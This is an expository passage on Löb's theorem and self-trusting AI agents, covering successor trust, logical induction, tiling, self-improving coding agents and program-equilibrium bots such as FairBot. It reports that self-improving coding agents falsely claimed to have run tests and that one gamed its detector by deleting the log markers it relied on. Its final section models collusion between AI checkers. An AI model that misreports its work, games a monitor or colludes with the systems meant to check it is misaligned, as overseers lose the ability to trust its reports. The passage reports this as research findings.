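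No contradiction follows from these constants, because any proof mentions only finitely many of them and we can always assign natural numbers to those. But we cannot assign natural numbers to all of them, since an infinite sequence of natural numbers cannot keep decreasing. Weaver's guarantee about false sentences covers any finite number of layers, so it is unclear what an agent has established when it proves something with κ₁ layers. He suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem has a standard solution as it is usually posed.

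### Reasoning about a smarter successor

In papers from 2014 and 2015, Fallenstein and Soares discuss the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox together, and argue that the same difficulties would appear outside the simple logical setting.

They also considered agents with two parts. A suggester, which can be arbitrarily complex, proposes an action together with a proof that the action is safe, and a simple verifier carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The parent can reason about such a successor without predicting its actions, because understanding the verifier is enough to prove that the successor will never act without a valid proof. But the parent still cannot infer from the existence of a valid proof that the action is safe, so the design removes the need to foresee the successor's choices but does not overcome Löb's obstacle.

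In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar tried to put this kind of trust into practice in the proof checker HOL4. They implemented the principle "if P is provable, then P" for the checker's own logic by assuming there is a large cardinal, an infinite set so large that the usual axioms cannot prove it exists. This assumption gives the logic a model in which all its theorems are true. For programs that replace themselves, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals. The trust therefore rests on axioms much stronger than the logic being trusted, as Löb's theorem requires.

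### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

The remedies so far still require an agent to prove that its action will succeed. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities, but Demski and colleagues note that he did not derive a positive result about successors from this.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász took a step in that direction the same year, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They looked for a way to assign a probability Pr(P) to every sentence P, including sentences about Pr itself. Their reflection principle requires, for every sentence P and all rational numbers a and b:

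if a < Pr(P) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(P) < b") = 1.

Under the reflection principle in "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" (2013), an agent that gives P a probability of 0.7 is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and likewise for any narrower range around 0.7. The paper uses a fixed-point theorem from topology to prove that for any consistent theory there are coherent probabilities that satisfy this principle and make the theory's axioms certain. Tarski's theorem rules out a predicate that matches truth exactly, but the agent's description of its own probabilities can be as accurate as we like.

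The agent may still be wrong about the exact value of one of its own probabilities. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1". If Pr(G) were less than 1, the principle would make the agent certain of this, and so certain of G, which is a contradiction. Therefore Pr(G) = 1 and G is false. The agent is certain that Pr(G) exceeds 0.999, or any other number below 1, but it is also certain, wrongly, that Pr(G) is less than 1.

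This small error breaks Löb's proof. If □P means "P has probability 1", D2 holds but D3 fails for G, because G has probability 1 but the agent assigns probability 0 to the statement "G has probability 1". If □P instead means "P has probability at least 0.9", D2 fails, because P and P → Q can each have probability 0.9 while Q has only 0.8.

Demski and colleagues point out that no feasible computation produces these probabilities. The principle also concerns only the agent's beliefs about its present probabilities, but trusting a successor, or a later version of itself, requires some relation between present and future beliefs.

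*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, describes an algorithm with such a relation. The algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day as it reasons. Levine explains them as the prices of shares: no trader who computes in polynomial time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profit by trading at these prices. Let Pₙ(φ) be the price of sentence φ on day n, let Eₙ be the algorithm's expectation on that day, and let f(n) be some later day. For suitable sequences of sentences φₙ, thresholds pₙ and widths δₙ, the self-trust theorem states that

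Eₙ[1(φₙ) · I(Pₙ′(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[I(Pₙ′(φₙ) > pₙ)], where n′ = f(n).

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if not. I is a gradual test of whether the later probability exceeds pₙ. It is 0 up to pₙ, rises in a straight line to 1 at pₙ + δₙ, and stays at 1 above that. ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks towards zero as n grows. For example, if pₙ is 80%, the algorithm now gives φₙ a probability of at least about 80%, conditional on its later giving φₙ a probability above 80%, without access to the reasoning that will lead to that later probability.

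It matters that the test is gradual when a sentence refers to its own price. Let χ be the sentence "the later price of χ is below one half", which is false if that price is one half or more. An exact test would therefore require the algorithm to give χ a probability of at least one half on a supposition that makes χ certainly false. In fact the price of χ settles so close to one half that a gradual test of fixed width barely counts it as above one half.

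This kind of self-trust is not a proof of soundness. If the algorithm's theory is PA, the probability it assigns to PA's consistency approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem is also about the long run, so it does not bound the error on any particular day. And it concerns the later beliefs of the same algorithm, while a parent needs to judge the actions of a successor that may work differently.

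### Giving up introspection

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) approaches the problem through the modal logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. In these logics, BP means that an agent believes P, and KP means that it knows P. The standard logic of belief has counterparts of D1 to D3. The third counterpart, BP → BBP, means that agents are aware of what they believe. The logic also includes the assumption ¬B⊥, which means that agents never believe a contradiction.

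These assumptions are incompatible if the agent can also reason about self-referential sentences. Löb's theorem then holds for belief. The agent believes the axiom ¬B⊥, which is the same as B⊥ → ⊥, so it also believes ⊥.

Ahrenbach proposes dropping BP → BBP and the corresponding principle for knowledge. One of his two logics instead has the axiom that if an agent believes P, it does not believe that it fails to know P. The other has the weaker axiom that such an agent does not know that it fails to know P. He calls both logics "Löb-safe" because Löb's theorem cannot be derived in them. An agent can then believe in general that its beliefs are consistent, but it is sometimes unaware of what it believes.

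This may work for belief, but it does not work for knowledge. Both logics keep the axiom KP → P and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960 that these two are enough for a paradox. Let R be equivalent to ¬KR. If the agent knows R, then R is true, so the agent does not know R. This proves ¬KR, and therefore R. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows R, which contradicts ¬KR. The argument does not use introspection, so removing introspection does not block it. Ahrenbach's proofs about his logics do not reveal the problem because their formal language has no sentence like R, although he insists that a realistic agent should be able to express such sentences.

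A designer cannot leave out D3 for an agent that acts on proofs in PA, because D3 is a theorem about provability in PA.

### Tiling without proof (2025)

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. This definition does not mention proof. A design tiles if an agent with that design trusts its own later decisions in this sense. They study agents that maximize expected utility according to updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned what situation it was in.

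Their standard example involves a perfect predictor who tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, you get $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10. But before the toss, the policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays. An agent that follows a more usual theory would want to change its code before the toss so that it would pay, and therefore does not trust its later self.

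The simplest updateless agent chooses its whole policy at once, with one action for every situation it might meet. If the world rewards only outward behaviour, it is easy to prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for any policy that includes self-modification there is an equally good one that behaves the same way without it. But this agent has no need to trust a successor, because it has already worked out every later choice, whereas a realistic agent builds a successor to do work it has not done itself.

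Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an agent that makes one choice at a time and knows its later choices only as the output of the same decision rule. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it will press a green or red button twice, and doesn't remember the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other press to be red, it presses red too, and would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

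They prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself if several assumptions hold, one of which excludes failures of this kind. If the world is fair, a modification that forces one later choice is worth as much as leaving the code alone and making that choice anyway. Neither is worth more than the best possible combination of present and later choices. The agent assumes that its later self, left to decide on its own, will do at least as well as this best combination, so it gains nothing by modifying itself.

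The theorem depends most on that last assumption, which Demski and colleagues call Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent need not know what its later self will choose, but its estimate of how good the choice will be must be as high as if it did. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The online note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that if the estimate falls short by an amount ε, a modification can look at most ε better than leaving the code alone, because the other steps of the proof do not magnify the error. This result does not explain how an agent could make ε small.

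Logical induction seems a natural source of such estimates, but its early probabilities can be almost anything, and an updateless agent relies on its earliest probabilities. The agent's policy would also have to depend on all its current probabilities, and a sentence listing them is far longer than any sentence to which it has assigned a probability. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished modification by Sam Eisenstat that deals with this length problem, and conjecture that further conditions would lead to a theorem.

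James Payor returned to agents that use proofs in *Working through a small tiling result*, an online post from May 2025. He proposes that an agent prove that there will be proofs of safety, instead of proving safety itself. In the valve example, the parent can show that if the successor opens the valve, then T proves that the tank never overflows. To show this, the parent needs only the successor's code and the fact that T can verify which setting the successor chose.

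Like Weaver's rule, this requires someone outside T to make the last step from "T proves that the tank is safe" to "the tank is safe". If the successor may also accept a proof that a safety proof exists, the parent can show only that T proves that T proves the tank is safe. Removing the extra "T proves that" would require □□P → □P, which is another instance of soundness.

### Testing instead of proof

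The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the demand for proof altogether. Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced it in May 2025 as a practical relative of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. It consists of a growing archive of coding agents, each of which is a program that uses a fixed language model to edit software. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Pick an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
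2. Let it examine records of its own failures and propose a change to its own code.
3. Run the changed agent on a set of programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Keeping weaker agents matters because some become ancestors of the best ones. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Newer models have since overtaken both scores, but the relevant result is the improvement, which came from changes to the agent's code while the language model stayed the same.

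In October 2025, a group including Schmidhuber published the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which addresses a weakness in this procedure, that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. It therefore rates an agent by the results of its whole line of descendants, and it found better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine in less computing time. This addresses the question that made the logical setting hard, whether a successor will build good successors of its own, but only by building some of them and measuring how they perform.

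Löb's theorem doesn't limit testing, because testing doesn't require a proof about unseen proofs. Tests provide statistical evidence. To be 95% confident that a successor fails on fewer than one task in a thousand, we need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. The tests also have to resemble the tasks the successor will meet later. A score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Choosing the best of many agents by their scores on the same tasks also makes the winner look better than it is.

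A successor can also raise its score without getting better at what the score was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues found that some agents claimed to have run software tests when they had not, and set up an experiment to reduce this. Their detector relied on markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers.

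## Agents that act on proofs about themselves and each other (2010–2026)

Löb's theorem is an obstacle for an agent that has to trust its successor, because PA proves □P → P only for sentences P that it already proves. But this implication is easy to prove for some programs. Suppose a program does something whenever there is a proof in PA that it will, and let P be the statement that it does. PA can then prove □P → P from the program's code, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

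Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, posed the simplest case as an online puzzle in 2010. A program looks for a proof that it will output 1. If it finds a proof, it outputs 1. Otherwise, it outputs 0. If P is the sentence "this program outputs 1", the code makes P equivalent to □P, so P is a Henkin sentence and the program outputs 1. Slepnev limited the search to proofs up to some enormous length. For now, we suppose that programs can search all PA proofs and still give an answer, which no real computer can do.

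### FairBot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so on the standard analysis both players defect.

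J. V. Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 studied a game in which the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing a move. One such program, which Levine calls CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit CliqueBot, neither would gain by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would defect against it. But CliqueBot also defects against a copy with one extra comment in its code.

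In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and four co-authors described a less fragile program, FairBot. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though they seem to face an infinite regress. Each needs a proof that the other cooperates before it will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them answered incorrectly at first, with most expecting the programs to defect.

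In fact the programs cooperate. Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate with each other".

1. Suppose PA proves P. It then proves that each FairBot cooperates, so each finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates.
2. PA can carry out step 1 by examining the two programs, so PA ⊢ □P → P.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P.
4. The proofs that the FairBots are looking for therefore exist, and both cooperate.

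The regress argument assumes that a proof about one FairBot must first follow the other's search to its end, which would mean following the first one's search, and so on. Löb's proof avoids this regress by using the sentence L. Mutual defection had looked no less self-consistent than mutual cooperation, just as a Henkin sentence had seemed as likely to be false as true.

A program is exploited if it cooperates while its opponent defects. FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent does, so it is never exploited if everything PA proves about the programs' outputs is true. Consistency of the proof system would not be enough. Suppose FairBot instead used the consistent but unsound system N, which is PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. An opponent that cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise will always defect, but N proves that this opponent cooperates,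 so FairBot would cooperate and be exploited.

Critch points out that FairBot's behaviour conflicts with causal decision theory, in which an agent chooses actions by their effects. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither printout affects the other, so an agent following causal decision theory would print "defect". But a program that printed "defect" would not be FairBot, and its opponent would have read different code.

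Newcomb's problem has a similar structure. A reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if it predicts that you will leave behind a second box, which holds $1,000. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, counts taking both boxes as a failure of causal decision theory, because he judges a way of deciding by whether an agent would want to commit to it in advance. By that standard, FairBot is right to cooperate.

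### Working out a match with provability logic

FairBot is what Bárász and his co-authors call a modal agent. A modal agent's choice depends only on which statements about its opponent's behaviour are provable, so we can write that choice as a formula with □. If two FairBots play each other, and A means that the first cooperates and B that the second does, then A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A describe their match. Every letter on the right is inside a □, so the logic GL determines the solution.

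We can find it on a chain of worlds like the one in the section on provability logic. At world 0, the dead end, □A and □B are true, so both programs cooperate there. At world 1, □A and □B are true because A and B hold at world 0, and the same reasoning applies at each world further up the chain.

The table gives the first program's choice in four matches. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects.

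| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

The last column gives the actual outcome. PA proves that a program makes a certain choice only if the program makes that choice at every world. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, where PA counts as inconsistent, so PA does not prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA + Con(PA) rules out that world and proves that FairBot defects.

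Bárász and his co-authors used this difference to design PrudentBot. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could safely defect and get 3. PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA + Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot passes both tests. CooperateBot fails the second, so PrudentBot defects against it.

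### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem can just as easily lead to a bad outcome. Duclaux and colleagues study CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. When two CupodBots play each other, a proof of the statement P, "both CupodBots defect", would make both of them defect. PA therefore proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. Both CupodBots then defect, although each cooperates by default.

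A single agent can do the same kind of damage to itself. Suppose an agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Let A be the value of the bill it takes and U the money it ends up with, so that U = A by the rules. The agent has access to the rules and to its own code. It considers two statements in order and acts on the first one that PA proves:

1. "If A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0." If PA proves this, the agent takes the $5.
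2. "If A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 10." If PA proves this, it takes the $10.

The second statement follows immediately from the rules. The first seems false, because taking $10 would not leave the agent with nothing. Yet PA proves it. Let P be the first statement:

- If PA proves P, the agent takes the $5, so A = 5 and U = 5. The first half of P is then true.
- Since A is not 10, the second half has a false antecedent, so it is true as well.
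- PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA ⊢ □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P.

The agent therefore takes the $5. The implication it proved, "if A = 10 then U = 0", is true because A is 5. Its mistake is to treat this implication as a prediction of what would happen if it took the $10. Researchers call such a proof spurious and call the example the five-and-ten problem.

The result depends on the order of the search. An agent that considers the second statement first will take the $10, because PA proves that statement from the rules. A proof of P would then no longer lead the agent to take the $5, so the argument for □P → P fails at its first step. An agent that searches all proofs from shortest to longest would probably also be safe here, since the proof from the rules takes only a few lines and the spurious one must include an analysis of the agent's code. But in a more complicated environment,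 the proof from the rules might be the longer one.

A more dependable remedy is a rule known as playing chicken with the universe. The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take the $10, and takes the $10 if it finds one. It then does the same for the $5. Suppose PA proved P. By the rules, A = 10 implies U = 10, but under P it implies U = 0, so PA would also prove that A is not 10. The agent would then take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it does not prove P, and the agent goes on to the second statement and takes the $10. A drawback is that PA cannot prove that the agent leaves the $5 behind, even though the agent does leave it.

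Specialists can overlook spurious proofs too. In a 2022 paper on open-source game theory, Critch, Dennis and Russell describe a program called DIMCID, which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They say that it cooperates with CooperateBot, for example. Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against every opponent, given a long enough search. Let P be "DIMCID defects". A proof of P easily yields a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", because P contradicts "DIMCID cooperates". DIMCID would find that proof and defect, whatever its opponent does. So PA proves □P → P and therefore, by Löb's theorem, P.

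### Payor's lemma

James Payor, whose work on successors appeared in the last section, found a result that can replace Löb's theorem in some of these arguments. Critch published it online in 2023. It states that if PA ⊢ □(□P → P) → P, then PA ⊢ P. The proof has five lines, each of them a theorem of PA:

1. P → (□P → P). This is a law of logic.
2. □P → □(□P → P). This follows from line 1 by D1 and D2.
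3. □P → P. This combines line 2 with the hypothesis.
4. □(□P → P). By D1, since PA proves line 3, it also proves that line 3 is provable.
5. P. This is modus ponens on line 4 and the hypothesis.

Line 3 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so we could finish the proof by citing that theorem. Payor instead uses his own hypothesis a second time. His proof therefore needs neither D3 nor a self-referential sentence like L.

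Since the proof uses only D1, D2 and ordinary logic, the lemma holds in the basic modal logic K and in every extension that keeps K's rules. Payor's lemma holds even in the model with a single world and an arrow from it to itself, where Löb's axiom fails. In that model □P has the same truth value as P, so □P → P is always true, and the lemma's hypothesis amounts to P itself. The lemma is thus much closer to a tautology than Löb's theorem is. However, its hypothesis is harder to establish than that of Löb's theorem, because it requires P to follow from the provability of □P → P.

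We can design agents that satisfy this hypothesis. For a group of any size, let E be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". Each agent cooperates if PA proves □E → E, the statement that if PA proves everyone cooperates, then everyone does. So if PA proves □E → E, all of them cooperate. PA can verify this from their code, so PA ⊢ □(□E → E) → E. By Payor's lemma, PA proves E, and the whole group cooperates.

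It is less obvious that these agents are safe from exploitation. A FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent cooperates, but these agents need only a proof of □E → E, which would be true even if someone defected, as long as E had no proof. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □E → E, it also proves E, so if PA is sound, everyone cooperates. Payor's lemma is enough to show that the group cooperates, but the guarantee against exploitation still relies on Löb's theorem.

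### Searches of limited length

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Let FairBotₖ be the program that considers only proofs of at most k symbols, and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. If k is too small for any useful proof, two copies of FairBotₖ defect. Making k large does not obviously change this, because Löb's argument turns a proof of L into a longer proof that L is provable, which might exceed the limit.

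Critch proved in 2016 that the two programs do cooperate once k is large enough. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k symbols". He makes four assumptions about the proof system, S:

- S can represent every computable function.
- S can write a number k with about log k symbols, for example in binary.
- Proofs in S can introduce abbreviations, so a long expression need not appear in full each time.
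- There is a computable function e such that S proves □ₖP → □ₑ₍ₖ₎□ₖP. This is D3 with a limit on how much longer the second proof is than the first.

Now let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that eventually outgrows e(c log k) for every constant c. The bounded Löb theorem of 2016 states:

If S ⊢ "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)", then there is a number k̂ such that S ⊢ "for every k > k̂, p(k)".

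For FairBotₖ, p(k) is "FairBotₖ cooperates with itself" and f(k) is k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so S proves the hypothesis from the program's code.

In place of L, the proof uses a formula L(k), equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but more slowly than f. S proves L(k) for all sufficiently large k in a single proof of fixed length. To get a proof for one particular k, we only have to add a few lines that mention k, whose binary numeral has about log₂ k digits (333 when k is 10¹⁰⁰). When k is large, the proof of L(k) therefore has fewer than g(k) symbols, and the rest of Löb's argument works.

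Pavel Pudlák had already studied the lengths of proofs about consistency. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch explains that those results did not quite apply, because his agents' code refers to the lengths of proofs about the agents themselves. He also proves that two FairBots with different limits cooperate if both limits are large enough and each program gets some extra proof length to allow for the size of its opponent's code. The peer-reviewed version of both theorems is in Critch (2019), *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*.

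Programs can also cooperate without proofs. Levine describes programs that simulate their opponent and respond to what it does. If two programs always simulated each other, they would never finish, so each occasionally acts without simulating. Suppose a program cooperates outright 5% of the time and otherwise copies what its simulated opponent does. Against itself, it always cooperates, after 20 levels on average, counting the one that cooperates outright. This cooperation doesn't depend on Löb's theorem, but DefectBot exploits the program 5% of the time.

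### Whether the threshold is an ordinary number

In July 2016, Stevens objected in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* that k̂ might not be a natural number in the usual sense. No set of first-order axioms can exclude PA's nonstandard models, which contain extra elements beyond the ordinary numbers, and "there is a k̂" could be true in such a model only because of one of those elements. The theorem would then imply nothing about any FairBotₖ that we could run.

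This objection misplaces the words "there is a number k̂", which belong to the theorem about S, not to the sentence that S proves. That sentence contains a numeral for k̂, which names an ordinary number because it is a finite string of digits. If S is sound, the sentence is true of the ordinary numbers, and every FairBotₖ with k > k̂ cooperates with itself. The programs don't work inside a model either, since they check finite strings of symbols. Duclaux and colleagues state their version of the theorem with an ordinary natural number as the threshold, and have verified it by computer. Stevens allowed that the theorem might be correct and doubted only its application, but the objection fails there too.

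The published proof had a gap. Levine reports that the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found it while checking a list of open problems and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July 2026. Levine now says that applying the theorem to a specific system requires establishing "internal domination" and then using the repaired cooperation argument.

The phrase suggests that the 2016 proof was missing an assumption that S can prove how fast f grows. At several points in the proof, S has to prove that one function eventually exceeds another, for example that f(k) exceeds the combined length of some other proofs. The original hypothesis says only that f does grow this fast. For some computable functions, S might be unable to prove this even when it is true, because it fails for nonstandard numbers in some model of S. On this reading, nonstandard numbers matter because they can prevent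 S from proving the result, not because k̂ might be one of them.

### What the Lean formalization settles

Critch's proof relied heavily on his fourth assumption. In the 2022 paper with Dennis and Russell, the assumption was that S can check a proof of n symbols with a proof whose length is at most proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues replace this assumption with a theorem. Their system is PA with two added symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and they prove that the length of the checking proof is at most a degree-16 polynomial in n.

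This weaker bound is enough because Löb's argument only requires checking proofs whose length is at most a power of log k. Any power of log k is eventually much smaller than k, though k may have to be very large. For example, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³². The other assumptions cause no difficulty, since PA can represent computable functions, the system writes numbers in binary, and the new proof does not use abbreviations. The theorem that FairBotₖ cooperates with itself for all sufficiently large k therefore no longer depends on an assumption about proof checking.

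They also show that FairBotₖ defects against a CupodBot with the same limit, while CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot's code is FairBot's with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, because the axioms treat the actions alike. The two programs' searches therefore both succeed or both fail, and in either case the programs choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. This result holds for every k, and its proof doesn't use Löb's theorem.

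The formalization covers 78 pairings of twelve programs and decides 69 of them. The other nine depend on how hard it is to prove that a search fails, which can take a longer proof than the search allowed. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. Such a proof would make its own conclusion false, so if the system is sound, no such proof exists and the program defects. "This program defects" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k symbols.

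One of the nine pairings is between FairBotₖ and a program that defects only against CupodBot. The program tries to recognize CupodBot with a proof search of limit k. That search fails against FairBotₖ, so the program cooperates. FairBotₖ cooperates only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that the program's search with the same limit fails. If it can, the proof system can also prove, in about k symbols, that none of its proofs of up to about k symbols ends in a contradiction.

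For any fixed n, the system does prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many to check. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that the shortest proof of this statement has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0. It is an open problem whether about n symbols are enough, so Duclaux and colleagues report the outcomes of all nine pairings under both answers.

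The same problem affects PrudentBot. In the unlimited setting, PrudentBot could use PA + Con(PA) to confirm that FairBot's search against DefectBot fails. When proofs are limited to k symbols, a stronger system is not enough, because the proof must also fit within the limit. The bounded PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBotₖ if such short proofs exist, and defects against both if they do not. The original result about PrudentBot therefore does not yet have an unconditional bounded version, unlike the one about FairBot.

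Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. With eight programs, and assuming that the short proofs do not exist, every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. FairBotₖ is the only program that both players use with positive probability in every fully cooperative equilibrium. Such cooperation can be good or bad, depending on who is cooperating. The experiments model collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other, and the researchers regard greater transparency between such systems as a risk.

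### How long the proof has to be

The bounded theorem guarantees that some threshold k̂ exists without giving its value. Duclaux and colleagues do not compute it either, because part of their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that a proof exists but not how long it is. So a programmer cannot yet say how large k must be for two particular FairBots to cooperate.

Levine turns this into an open problem about Löb's theorem. Suppose □P → P has a proof of k symbols. He asks for the smallest function of k and the length of P that bounds the number of symbols in the shortest proof of P, for a given system and coding. A polynomial upper bound with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

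The twelve-line proof gives some idea of the answer. Apart from a part whose length depends on P, most of it is the given proof of □P → P, which is used once, at line 9. The main exception is line 11, where PA verifies the whole proof of L just completed. The degree-16 bound limits the length of this kind of verification, which suggests that a polynomial bound holds for Duclaux and colleagues' system. The explicit constants would still be missing, and a bound of degree 16 would be of little practical use. For a proof of a thousand symbols, it would allow 10⁴⁸ symbols before multiplying by a constant.

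Levine suggests starting with an experiment in which a researcher programs a bounded proof search in a weak system, writes out two specific agents, and records the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for larger agents would show whether that k appears to grow polynomially with the length of their code.
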